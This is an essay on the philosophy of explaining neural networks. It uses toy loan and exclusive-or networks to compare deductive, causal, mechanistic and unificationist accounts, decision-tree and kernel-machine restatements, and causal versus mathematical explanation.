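# Mathematical accounts of neural networks: when do they explain?

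## What is there to explain in a neural network, and what counts as explaining it?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, multiplies and adds them in a fixed order, and outputs another list of numbers. Such networks sort images, forecast the weather and produce the text of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Anyone who has a network's file can read every number in it, yet researchers who have these files say they do not understand the networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this strange because researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and alter any part at will. To judge the researchers' complaint, we need to know what an explanation is, and philosophers of science have disagreed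 about that since the 1940s.

### A network small enough to read

Take an invented network that a bank uses for loans. It has two inputs, an applicant's yearly income x and existing debt y, both in units of 10,000 euros. Two intermediate units each compute a weighted sum and replace any negative result with zero:

a = max(0, x − y)

b = max(0, y − 2)

The last step combines a and b into a score, s = a − 2b − 0.5, and the bank lends if s is above zero. The numbers that multiply the inputs and the units are the network's weights. This network has nine weights and added constants in total, including the zeros and ones omitted from the formulas, while a large language model has billions.

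This network is a classifier, a function that assigns each input to one of several classes, in this case "lend" and "refuse". On a plot of income against debt, the points where s equals zero form a line, called the decision boundary, that separates the two classes. The line bends at a debt of 20,000 euros. Below that debt, it takes one extra euro of income to offset each extra euro of debt, and above it, three. A classifier for photographs has thousands of inputs, so nobody can draw its decision boundary.

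Engineers normally start with random weights and train the network on a dataset of inputs paired with right answers, such as past borrowers and whether they repaid. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers as a single number, L. The derivative ∂L/∂w is the rate at which L rises as a weight w rises. Gradient descent moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers L, from w to w − η(∂L/∂w), where η is a small step size. After many repetitions, the loss is low. The network generalises if it also performs well on cases that the engineers held back from training. Because no human specified the trained weights, Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe networks as grown rather than built.

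### Several requests under one name

Philosophers call what is to be explained the explanandum, and whatever explains it the explanans. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, uses these terms to separate the different meanings of "explain the network". He distinguishes the system S in the world (borrowers and what happens to them), the data D sampled from it, the function F from inputs to outputs, the model M that computes F, and the optimisation procedure O that trained M. F and M differ because two models with different internals can compute the same function. Räz then writes each type of explanation as an arrow from explanans to explanandum.

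Suppose a classifier labels one photograph "wolf" and somebody asks why. A common answer is a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels with the most influence on the label. This explanation has the type M → ŷ, where ŷ is that single output. A broader request is to explain the whole function. For the bank's network, the bent boundary does this, since two sentences cover every applicant. If an outsider can only feed a network inputs and read its outputs, the most they can do is try fresh data D′ and look for regularities, which Räz writes as {D′, F} → F.

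Someone else may want to know what happens inside the network, in which case the explanandum is M itself. Researchers have trained small networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, and then worked out which steps the trained weights carry out. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks with quite different internals share one abstract procedure.

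A fourth request is about neural networks in general. Many networks generalise to new images, text and other data even though they have far more adjustable numbers than training examples, and people want to know why. One would expect such networks to memorise the examples and fail on anything new. Räz calls answers to such questions theoretical explanations, and in 2024 he found several promising proposals about generalisation but no satisfactory answer. There are also general questions about the mechanisms inside networks. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), research on these mechanisms has mostly described which ones trained networks contain, and has left largely open why training produces them.

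The types help separate what a bank's customer wants explained from what the explanation may need to include. A customer who doesn't want M or O explained may still need facts about M and O in the explanation of a refusal, because some of what explains an output is invisible from outside the model. Räz points out that people conflate the two when they say, as they often do, that customers have no interest in a model's inner workings.

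Explaining a network is different from using a network to explain the world. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart discusses a network trained on the orbits of the planets and then summarised with Newton's law of gravitation. The network seems to contain an explanation of the orbits, but its builders had put Newton's second and third laws into the design, and Beisbart's verdict is "explanation in, explanation out". He argues that scientists cannot tell whether an ordinary network that predicts well contains an explanation of anything in the world until they know much more about the network. Neuroscientists who use networks as models of the visual system face the same ambiguity, and *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* advises them to specify which aspects of the system the model explains and which features of the model explain them.

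### Rather than what?

A customer who asks "Why did I not get the loan?" usually has an alternative in mind. In 1980 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen built a theory of explanation on this observation. He argued that a why-question asks why one thing is so rather than any of the alternatives in a "contrast class", which depends on the context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* repeats his example of a warped electrical conductor. One person wants to know why this conductor is warped when the next one is straight, and another wants to know why it is warped now when it was straight before. An answer to one may be useless to the other.

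If the customer earns 40,000 euros and owes 30,000, then a is 1, b is 1, and the score is 1 − 2 − 0.5 = −1.5, so the network refuses. One useful way to explain why it refused rather than accepted is to list nearby inputs on the other side of the boundary. The network would have accepted the customer with the same debt and an income above 55,000, or with the same income and a debt below 25,000. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states how the input would have had to differ for the output to differ.

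The reply considers changes to the customer's figures but not to the network. The customer could instead ask why the bank used this model rather than another. A simpler network without unit b would have given a score of 0.5, and the customer would have got the loan. A list of nearby incomes doesn't answer that question, which is about a choice the bank made. For this reason Räz rejects the view that all explanations are contrastive. A contrast narrows the range of acceptable answers and may exclude what needs explaining. Some useful questions involve no contrast. If a clerk mistyped the debt, for example, "Which figures about me did you use?" can be the right question.

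Interests may decide which question someone asks without also deciding what counts as an answer. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen's theory puts no limit on which facts may count as relevant, so the position of the planets could "explain" the hour of somebody's death. A defender can reply that current science rules out astral influence, but this gives little guidance where scientists themselves dispute whether a theory explains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the claim that interests select what is to be explained, which every theory can accept, from the much stronger claim that they also settle whether a given account explains it. The loan case doesn't support the stronger claim. The customer can ask about nearby incomes or about the bank's choice of model, but once the question is about nearby incomes, the answer depends on where the boundary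 lies.

### Four accounts of explanation

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948 that to explain something is to derive it from laws. The premises must be true, the statement to be explained must follow from them deductively, and the derivation must need at least one law of nature. For example, one can derive the position of Mars next year from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and their present positions and velocities. The standard counterexample is a flagpole. From its height h and the sun's angle θ one can derive the length of its shadow, h/tan θ, and this seems to explain the shadow. One can derive the height from the shadow equally well, but nobody thinks that the shadow explains the height. The bank's network raises the same problem. One can calculate the income of 40,000 from the score of −1.5 and the debt of 30,000, but the refusal does not explain the income.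 On Hempel and Oppenheim's account, explaining a network would require laws from which its behaviour follows. The deduction is easy, since the formula and input together entail the output, but it is doubtful whether the formula of one network is a law. It holds of a single object, although it also fixes what the output would have been for other inputs, which a mere coincidence would not.

A second account, which James Woodward developed, explains an outcome by what makes a difference to it. C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E, where an intervention is a deliberate change that affects E only through C. A good explanation then answers what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* applies the test to a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant.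 A true generalisation about men who take the pill implies that he will not become pregnant, but the pills don't explain this because he would not become pregnant without them either. Applied to a network, the account calls for experiments on its parts. Holding b at zero for the refused customer raises the score from −1.5 to 0.5, which turns the refusal into a loan, whereas the customer is still refused if a is held at zero instead. The account also requires stating the range over which a generalisation holds. "One euro of debt costs three euros of income" holds under changes to the debt only while the debt is above 20,000 euros, much as Hooke's law describes a spring only until it is overstretched.

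Knowing what makes a difference to an effect can leave unexplained how the effect comes about. A randomised trial, for example, may establish that a drug brings recovery without showing how it does so. The philosophers known as the new mechanists want an explanation to describe the parts of a system, their organisation, and the steps by which they jointly produce the effect. Their standard example is the nerve impulse, which they explain by the structure of the cell membrane and the order in which its ion channels open and close. They disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. Carl Craver holds that Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the impulse is only a sketch of a mechanism, because it leaves out the molecules that open the channels; his critics reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. A mechanistic explanation of the bank's network would describe what each part does: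 a measures how far income exceeds debt, b becomes active when debt is heavy, and the last step subtracts twice b from a. In a large network, researchers have to identify the parts themselves, and single units are often the wrong parts to study. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* notes that researchers in this field, mechanistic interpretability, do not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description.

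For Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher, explanation is unification, the derivation of many different facts from few patterns of argument. Newton, for example, covered falling bodies and planets with one theory. Kitcher also uses unification to account for why a flagpole's shadow doesn't explain its height. We already explain the sizes of flagpoles, mountains and organisms by how they came about, so a second pattern that derives sizes from shadows would add no new conclusions. One objection is that Newton's laws also let us derive the planets' present positions from their future ones. These backward derivations unify as much as the forward ones, but we don't take the future to explain the present. For neural networks, Beisbart finds the fact that every output follows from "input plus function" too superficial a resemblance to count as unification, because the function differs each time. The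 procedure shared by the modular-addition networks is a better candidate, because one description covers networks whose wiring had looked unrelated.

These accounts can suit different questions. The difference-making account is most useful to the refused customer. Someone puzzled by generalisation wants an explanation that covers many networks, and they wouldn't get that from a list of nearby incomes or a description of what one unit does.

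### What is computed, how, and in what

Two people can explain the same network correctly and still answer different questions, because they describe it at different levels. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels. The computational level concerns what a system computes and why that computation is appropriate. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedure it uses, and the implementation level concerns how these are physically realised. Marr's example was a cash register. It adds, and addition is appropriate because shoppers expect the same total whatever order they put their goods on the counter. We can explain this without describing the register's gears.

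An account at the top level can predict surprising behaviour. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes work that began from the training objective of language models, which is to predict the next piece of a text. Given that objective, models should do better when the right answer is a common string of words or digits, even on tasks where commonness ought not to matter. When researchers asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count letters, it was right 97 percent of the time if the answer was 30 and 17 percent of the time if it was 29. The figures are dated, but the explanation is interesting because it connects an odd pattern of errors to what the training rewarded, without examining the network's internals.

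Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that we know a network's weights and the matrix multiplications that use them, which is formally almost everything there is to know at the implementation level. When people say they do not understand a network, they lack knowledge at the two levels above. However, researchers do not all assign work to the same levels. Ku and colleagues place circuits, meaning subsets of units and connections that carry out some behaviour, at the implementation level, alongside the study of neural circuits in brains, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi place the search for internal procedures at the algorithmic level. Anyone who claims to have explained a network "at the algorithmic level" therefore needs to define the term. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* attributes part of the disagreement among earlier analysts to comparisons that mixed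 levels.

An account can also be correct, at a suitable level, and still only show how something could come about. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation, while a how-actually explanation shows how the thing does come about. One candidate explanation of why networks can fit such varied data is an early theorem that a suitable network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. Räz counts this as a how-possibly explanation for two reasons. First, the proof doesn't match networks to functions through the training that engineers use, so it doesn't guarantee that training would find the match. Second, the early results concerned shallow networks, which could need exponentially many parameters as the input grew. The theorem is true, but it may not explain why the networks people actually train succeed.

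### Graspable and true

According to *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* (Prasetya, 2022), the philosophers Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher hold that complexity makes no difference to whether something is an explanation. A derivation with a billion steps would then explain as well as one with five. Räz disagrees. He thinks something is an explanation only if it has enough basis in fact and people can grasp it well enough, at least after suitable training.

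It is hard for an explanation to be both true and understandable. The complete history of one output includes the whole model, its training data, the training run and where each of these came from. All of it is true, but no one can take it in. So the explainer leaves things out, averages, or idealises, which means distorting some facts on purpose to make the rest manageable. Every such step gives up some truth. People can also feel strongly that they understand an account that explains very little, so this feeling is a poor sign that the simplification kept the right facts.

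Part of the disagreement with Erasmus and his co-authors disappears if we separate an explanation from a person's understanding of it. Beisbart's conditions for explanatory understanding do this. There has to be an explanation, and it has to be broadly correct. The person has to accept it, with justification, and be able to reason with it, for instance by inferring what would happen if the facts were slightly different. A billion-step derivation might be a broadly correct explanation, but no human reader could reason with it. The last condition also lets us test whether someone grasps an explanation without relying on anyone's feelings. For example, we could ask the customer what difference a debt of 22,000 euros would have made.

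The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the trade-off by using only models simple enough to read in full, such as short lists of rules. She argues that approximate explanations of opaque models are bound to be wrong somewhere. Räz worries that a simpler model may predict worse and so be less true to the world, even if it is easier to understand. How much this matters depends on the data. He sides with Rudin on tables of named quantities such as income and debt, citing results in which readable models perform about as well as opaque ones. The bank therefore has little excuse for using an opaque model. Räz doesn't offer readable models as a solution for photographs and text.

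Räz asks authors who cannot avoid idealising to at least label the result as idealised. He adds that later authors often drop the label, and readers then mistake the simplified account for how the network actually works.

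## Is the complete formula of a network an explanation of it?

The complete formula of a network is accurate and leaves nothing out. If that were enough for an explanation, printing the weights would explain the network. To see what might still be missing, we can take a network small enough to describe completely in several ways and compare the descriptions.

### Exclusive-or by hand

This network has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two intermediate units. Like the units of the bank's network, these intermediate units replace negative numbers with zero, an operation called ReLU ("rectified linear unit").

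h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

If each input is either 0 or 1, there are four cases:

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Logicians call this function exclusive-or.

Both units depend only on the sum of the inputs, s = x1 + x2, so we can also write the network as a rule with three cases:

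- if s is 0 or less, y = 0
- if s is between 0 and 1, y = s
- if s is above 1, y = 2 − s

Each case covers a linear region, a set of inputs on which the network only computes a weighted sum and adds a constant. We could describe the network in words as "the output is 1 if exactly one input is 1", or "the network adds up its inputs and, once the sum passes 1, subtracts twice the excess".

All of these descriptions are correct, but they are useful for different things. The formula lets us calculate the output for any input, but we have to do some arithmetic before we notice that the function is exclusive-or. The three-case rule makes it obvious that the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and peaks when that sum is 1. The sentence about "exactly one input" is the easiest to remember, but it doesn't cover an input like (0.5, 0.5), for which this network outputs 1.

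That sentence is also true of networks that work differently. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, build exclusive-or as ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1). When both inputs are 1, both of their units output 0, whereas ours output 2 and 1 and cancel out. For the input (0.5, 0.5), their network outputs 0. "Exclusive-or" correctly describes what both networks do with zeros and ones, but not how either does it.

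For a network with a billion weights, the formula is proportionally longer, but a computer can still evaluate it. The list of linear regions can grow exponentially. A short description in words might still exist, but nobody will find it by looking at the formula. We found ours because there were only four cases to put in a table.

### A proof of every output

For the input (1, 1), the whole calculation is h1 = 1 + 1 = 2, h2 = 2 − 1 = 1, and y = 2 − 2·1 = 0. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such a trace the "straightforward explanation" and point out that it is a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. Every output of every network has a proof like this. But they think such a trace is usually a bad explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. They make a similar point about zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that can convince someone a statement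 is true without giving any idea why.

Suppose a network with a billion weights uses each one once to compute an output. Someone checking the proof of that output at one multiplication per second, day and night, would need almost 32 years. They would then be certain of the output, but the computer could have given them the same output at the start.

The formula is better than a single trace because it covers all inputs. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner accept that a network is, in one sense, just a giant composite function, with each layer applied to the result of the layer before, but they don't think that writing this function out explains how the network does what it does. The formula does pass Woodward's test, since we can use it to work out what would have happened if an input or a weight had been different, but we have to redo the calculation for every question.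 Someone who knows the three-case rule can answer infinitely many questions at once, because they know that any change that leaves the sum the same makes no difference.

### Are networks explainable already?

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that networks, however complex, are already explainable. They would call even the billion-step trace an explanation. In their view, something is an explanation because of how it is connected to what it explains, for instance by a valid deduction from true laws, and added complexity doesn't break this connection. If a law and some facts entail an outcome, so do the same facts and twenty narrower laws that together entail the first law. A mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism.

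Their example is an 18-layer classifier that sorts mammograms by breast density. To explain why it put an image in one category, they would list every weight and connection, the numbers that make up the image, and the rule that the classifier picks the most probable category. The category follows deductively from these. They admit that people would struggle to understand this explanation because it is so complex, and they use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that people understand better.

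This position has a drawback, which its defenders acknowledge. Suppose someone explains why some salt dissolved by saying that all salt dissolves in water, and adds that a magician had put a spell on this salt. Erasmus and colleagues hold that the spell makes the explanation worse but doesn't stop it from being one. They add that the complexity of accurate networks isn't irrelevant in this way, because the extra weights do something. But some weights may do nothing. For example, we could add a third unit to the exclusive-or network, h3 = ReLU(7·x1 − 3·x2), and multiply it by zero in the last step. The unit would appear in every trace, and only that zero would distinguish it from the units that matter. In a big network, nobody would find the zero by reading the trace.

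In *Axe the X in XAI* (XAI is short for "explainable AI"), Páez replies that the thesis is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced the output, known or unknown, since every output then has one. If it means a true text that somebody can write down, Páez gives several reasons for denying that we can always get one.

One objection to treating the complete formula as an explanation is that a list of weights doesn't contain the laws that Hempel and Oppenheim's account of explanation requires. Páez regards a trained model as a long conjunction of particular facts about one artefact, but writes earlier in the same chapter that the abstract nature of these models makes them "akin to a law of nature".

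Another argument is that nobody can verify the weights in the hidden layers, because many different settings would perform equally well and we can't tell which one produced the output. This is a real problem for outsiders. Someone who could only try zeros and ones on an exclusive-or network couldn't tell whether it was ours or the one that Courtois and colleagues describe. But researchers who have the file can look at the weights, and the argument doesn't address their complaint that they still don't understand the network.

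Páez has a stronger argument that we could see every weight and still not know how to relate the weights to the inputs. In a network, the effect of one input depends on the others. Even in our tiny example, raising x1 from 0 to 1 raises the output if x2 is 0 and lowers it if x2 is 1. Erasmus and colleagues can accept this, though, and say that it concerns understanding rather than explanation. The two sides then mostly disagree about the word "explanation", since both think that understanding is missing. Páez wants researchers to talk about "understandable AI" and to judge understanding by what people can do with a system.

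The argument from complexity has another gap. It shows that a longer derivation explains something if a shorter one of the same kind does, but not that listing weights explained anything in the first place. The trace for (1, 1) seems to explain why the output is 0, but probably because the reader notices that h2 cancels the contribution of h1 when both inputs are on. The trace doesn't include that observation, and the reader is less likely to notice it in a longer trace. So the complete formula may count as an explanation on a purely deductive account, if we define "law" broadly, but it isn't what researchers are asking for when they say they don't understand a network.

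### Neural networks as decision trees

The formula may be hard to read only because of its notation, in which case an equivalent form, such as a decision tree, could be readable. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as "Is the debt above 20,000 euros?", in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict, called a leaf. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, argues that neural networks are exactly equivalent to such trees, and lists interpretability among the benefits. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) formally proves the equivalence for networks that use ReLU and pass numbers only forwards.

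The proof relies on the fact that each ReLU unit is either on (its sum is positive) or off. Once we know which units are on, the network reduces to a weighted sum. So the tree tests one unit after another, and each leaf holds a linear formula. For the exclusive-or network, the first test is whether x1 + x2 is above 0, and the second is whether it is above 1. The three leaves are the three cases of our rule.

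For a small network this can be useful. The tree for the bank's network tests whether income is above debt and whether debt is above 20,000 euros. Both are true for the refused customer, and the leaf contains the formula s = x − 3y + 3.5. From this the customer can read off how much income it takes to offset an extra euro of debt.

But the number of leaves can double with every unit. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) uses this doubling to represent a tree with 2^M leaves using only M units, in a type of network derived from ReLU networks. Ten units can give up to 1,024 leaves, and 300 units can give more leaves than there are atoms in the observable universe. The actual number can be smaller because some combinations of "on" and "off" never occur. In our network, for example, h2 can't be on while h1 is off. With only two inputs, a single layer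 of 100 units divides the plane into at most 5,051 regions. But all 2^100 combinations are possible with 100 inputs or more, and photographs have many thousands of inputs. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* understates the difficulty of finding and storing all the regions when it calls this a challenge.

Even if explaining one output takes only the path that leads to it and not the whole tree, that path has about one question per unit, so it is roughly the trace again. The path also lacks the simple questions that make other trees readable. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) notes that a question can involve several features at once. In a photo classifier, a question might be whether some weighted sum of 150,000 brightness values is above 0.4.

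The trees that people do find readable split on one feature at a time, so they divide the inputs into boxes. Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, studies how well networks with one intermediate layer can imitate these trees. Kumar's measure of a function's complexity is, roughly, how large the weights of an infinitely wide network of this type have to be to compute it. A readable tree's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a box, but a ReLU network's output can only climb continuously. To climb from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.1, the slope has to rise to 10 and return to 0. Over a distance of 0.001, it has to reach 1,000. As the distance shrinks to nothing, the weights grow without limit, and Kumar proves that the tree's function has infinite complexity. Some obvious ways of smoothing the edges don't help when there are two or more inputs.

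Yet the tree's decisions are easy to match. For any box, Kumar constructs a smooth score of finite complexity that reaches 1 everywhere inside the box and nowhere outside it, so a cut-off at 1 reproduces every decision. Many very different scores give the same decisions.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an account behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the network's internal steps. The tree derived from a network's units follows those units one by one, but nobody can read it once the network is large. A short tree that tests one feature at a time is readable, but even if it agrees with the network on every decision, that agreement alone is no reason to think the tree describes what happens inside the network.

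### Neural networks as kernel machines

A second restatement brings in the training data. A kernel machine stores training examples and judges a new input x by comparing it with them:

y = Σ a_i K(x, x_i) + b

Here the kernel K measures how similar x is to the training example x_i, a_i is that example's weight, and b is a constant. It sounds as if we could explain this formula to a customer by saying "the bank refused you because you resemble these borrowers, who didn't repay". In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, Domingos (2020) proved a theorem that seems to put all ordinary neural networks in this form, and wrote that it "greatly ameliorates" their lack of interpretability.

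The derivation begins with the gradient ∇y(x), the list of rates at which the output for x changes as each weight changes. Training adjusts the weights to improve the output for x_i, and this also shifts the output for x. The shift is proportional to the dot product ∇y(x) · ∇y(x_i), which we get by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. Two inputs are therefore similar, in this sense, if the same changes to the weights move both outputs. The path kernel adds up this similarity over the whole path c(t) that the weights take during training:

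K(x, x_i) = ∫_c(t) ∇y(x) · ∇y(x_i) dt

The final output for x is its output before training plus the shifts caused by all the examples. To write this as a kernel machine, Domingos multiplies and divides the total shift from each example by the path kernel. The shift divided by the path kernel becomes the coefficient a_i. This is the average of −∂L/∂y_i (how strongly the loss pushes the output for example i upwards) over the course of training, weighting each moment by how similar x and x_i are then.

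So the coefficients depend on x, the input we want to classify. Suppose the push from one training example is 4 in the first half of training and 1 in the second. Input p has a similarity to this example of 3 in the first half and 1 in the second, and input q has 1 and then 3. Both have a path kernel of 4, but the example contributes 4·3 + 1·1 = 13 to the output for p and only 4·1 + 1·3 = 7 to the output for q, so its coefficient is 3.25 for p and 1.75 for q. In a normal kernel machine, the example would contribute the same amount to both outputs, because p and q are equally similar to it.

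Domingos concedes that a_i and b both depend on x, unlike in typical kernel machines, but thinks the coefficients play much the same role. Courtois and colleagues find the dependence "difficult to interpret". They point out that the rate at which the network's output changes at each moment of training is exactly a kernel machine, but the finished network is not. The problem with the coefficients goes away if the similarities stay constant during training, as they do in linear regression, but in practical networks the similarities change.

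Later work has made the result more exact without removing this difficulty. Domingos assumed infinitely small training steps. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) handles finite steps and represents the trained model as an ensemble of kernel machines, one for each step. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) extend the theorem to training on random batches of data and to Adam, a widely used refinement of gradient descent. Their formula gives the expected output, with an error proportional to the step size. They confirm that the coefficients depend on both the input and the training. They also assume a smoothness that ReLU lacks, so their result doesn't cover the exclusive-or network above.

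Still, the kernel formula adds information that the final weights don't contain, because it shows how each training example changed the output. To compute it, we need the weights from every stage of training and the gradient for every training example at each stage.

Courtois and colleagues first trained a small network to tell points in a disc from points on a ring around it. The network classified all 1,024 training points correctly, and the examples the kernel picked out as most similar to a point were much like its ordinary neighbours. They then trained a larger network to fill in the outline of a shape. It was almost always right on shapes like those in training but failed on more complicated ones. They take this as support for Domingos, since a machine that works by comparing inputs with training examples should do badly on inputs unlike those examples.

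But Courtois and colleagues also report a network that learned the correct algorithm for its task, filling in a single row of pixels. This only requires keeping track of whether the number of boundary pixels so far is odd or even, which a network can do by repeating exclusive-or. They designed an architecture around this and trained it on rows with 10 boundary pixels. On rows with 20, its error was about one in ten million. As far as Domingos's theorem applies, it gives the same form of equation for a network that has found the rule and for one that hasn't, so the form of the equation can't explain the difference between them. To explain it, one would have to look at the particular kernel or at the network.

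### Explaining the recipe instead

If no restatement of the trained network is both exact and readable, we might instead try to understand what produced it, as Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argued in 2019. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network's knowledge about many kinds of objects is spread over millions of weights, and there may be no short description of what they do. Lillicrap and Kording therefore think we should try to understand what the code specifies: the architecture, the training objective, and the learning rule. They conjecture that brains are similar, and that neuroscientists would find the rules of development and learning far easier to understand than the resulting connections.

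How far this is right depends on the network. The modular-addition networks did turn out to have a short description, and so does exclusive-or. It seems less likely that there is one for a network that has to know what thousands of kinds of objects look like from every side. (Whether brevity is also what makes a description a good explanation is a separate matter.)

A short recipe can also leave a lot unexplained. The same 100 lines of code produce a classifier for wolves or for tumours, depending on the data. Even with the data fixed, it is hard to predict what training will find. In the row-filling experiments, layers of width 2 could in principle compute the right answer, but below width 8 training never found a solution unless Courtois and colleagues started it very close to one. From width 8 upwards, it always found one. Changing the size of one of the filters made training fail at every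 width. So the recipe matters a great deal, but nobody could have predicted these results from the code without training the networks.

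## Are explanations of a network causal or mathematical?

To explain the refused loan, we held unit b at zero and saw the score rise. People look for causes by making changes like this, and Woodward developed his account of explanation with causes in mind. But the score is a sum, 1 − 2 − 0.5 = −1.5, and numbers don't cause each other. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, concludes that networks are mathematical objects and that, strictly speaking, we should not explain them by causes.

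### Does a network have causes?

Buijsman gives two reasons. First, textbooks introduce a machine-learning model as a function that an optimisation procedure fits to data, and people who want the model explained want to know how this function behaves. Second, the model is software, and a program is distinct from the computer that runs it. If a faulty memory chip made the bank's computer print "lend" for our refused customer, we would say that the computer had malfunctioned, not that the network had accepted the customer. Some philosophers therefore classify programs as abstract artefacts, which people create for a purpose and which set a standard that a physical machine can fail to meet. Abstract objects don't cause anything, so on this view any causes are in the bank's computer rather than in the network it runs.

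Erasmus and colleagues argue instead that these explanations are causal. They apply Wesley Salmon's theory, in which a causal process carries its own structure continuously through space and time, as a sound wave does, and a causal interaction occurs when such processes meet and change each other. In their mammogram classifier, they count the input of the image and each layer's operations as causal processes, and the signals between units as causal interactions.

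Buijsman agrees that something causal happens whenever a computer runs a network. But the physical events in the computer match the network's units only loosely. A chip may calculate thousands of units at once, or store a value and fetch it later, so a "signal" between two units needn't be anything that travels along a wire. Erasmus and colleagues themselves see no need to describe the hardware unless a classification depends on it.

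I think much of this dispute goes away once we say what we want explained. "Why did this computer print 'refuse' on Tuesday?" has a causal answer that involves electricity. "Why does this network give −1.5 for an income of 4 and a debt of 3?" has the same answer whether we run the network on any working computer or calculate it by hand. Researchers mostly ask the second kind of question. If Buijsman is right about that kind, Salmon's theory doesn't apply to it, and anyone who uses Woodward's theory has to show that it works without causes. Buijsman tries to show this. If the attempt succeeds, researchers could go on doing the same experiments.

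### "Had this weight been different"

Buijsman replaces causation with counterfactual dependence. The output depends on the input and the weights, and the trained function depends on the data and the training procedure. For example, some face-recognition systems were much less accurate for people with darker skin, and the gap shrank when engineers added more faces with darker skin to the training data. The make-up of the data therefore explains why the gap was large rather than small.

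Woodward defines an intervention on X, made to see its effect on Y, by four conditions that all use the word "cause". Buijsman removes the word and argues that a network can still meet the conditions. For the refused customer, let X be unit b, let Y be the score, and let the intervention be to hold b at zero:

1. The intervention changes X. Here b becomes 0 instead of 1.
2. It overrides whatever else normally determines X. The customer's debt no longer affects b.
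3. It affects Y only through X. The score rises from −1.5 to 0.5 only because the term −2b disappears. Cutting the debt to 20,000 euros would also make b zero, but it would raise a from 1 to 2 and the score to 1.5, so it isn't an intervention on b.
4. It is statistically independent of anything that affects Y by another route. An analyst who switched b off only for high earners would confuse the effect of b with the effect of income.

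It is still unclear what such changes mean in mathematics, where nothing could have been otherwise. The bank's function has the weight −2 on b, and a formula with a different weight defines a different function. But "had this weight been −0.25" can simply mean "had the bank used the function with −0.25 instead", which gives 1 − 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.25 and grants the loan. The bank could have used that function, and we can check the result by running the changed program.

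The puzzle is harder when an explanation cites a theorem, because the matching counterfactual supposes that the theorem is false. On one common view, every conditional that starts from an impossibility is trivially true, so we can't use any of them to work out what makes a difference. Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017), in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, propose a way to tell true ones from false ones. Their example is a North American cicada that emerges every 13 years. Because 13 is prime, the cicada rarely coincides with predators that have shorter cycles. They consider what would happen if 13 also had the factors 2 and 6. They change multiplication so that 2 × 6 gives 13, keep as much other arithmetic as they can without contradiction, and keep the match between numbers and years. A 13-year cicada would then meet two-year and six-year predators, so it would not have evolved a 13-year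 cycle. If 13 instead had the factors 19 and 23, the cicada would still avoid predators, since none in its environment have such long cycles.

Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, objects that the change can't stay so local. If 2 × 6 is 13 and 6 is still 2 × 3, then 2 × 2 × 3 is 13. But 2 × 2 is still 4 and 4 × 3 is still 12, so the same product is also 12. Baron and his co-authors could avoid the contradiction by giving up the rule that the grouping of factors doesn't matter, but that would change much more of arithmetic than one fact about 13. They also assume that the cicada counterfactuals are true and look for a procedure that makes them true, so the procedure isn't independent evidence that the primeness of 13 makes a difference.

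In *A Counterfactual Approach to Explanation in Mathematics* (2020), the same three philosophers extend the idea to pure mathematics. They count "if A, then B" as true when some world, possible or impossible, where A and B both hold is closer to ours than any world where A holds and B doesn't. Buijsman borrows this definition for networks. As far as I can see, he doesn't need the impossible worlds for changes to inputs, weights or training data, because all of those changes are possible.

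### Equations run both ways

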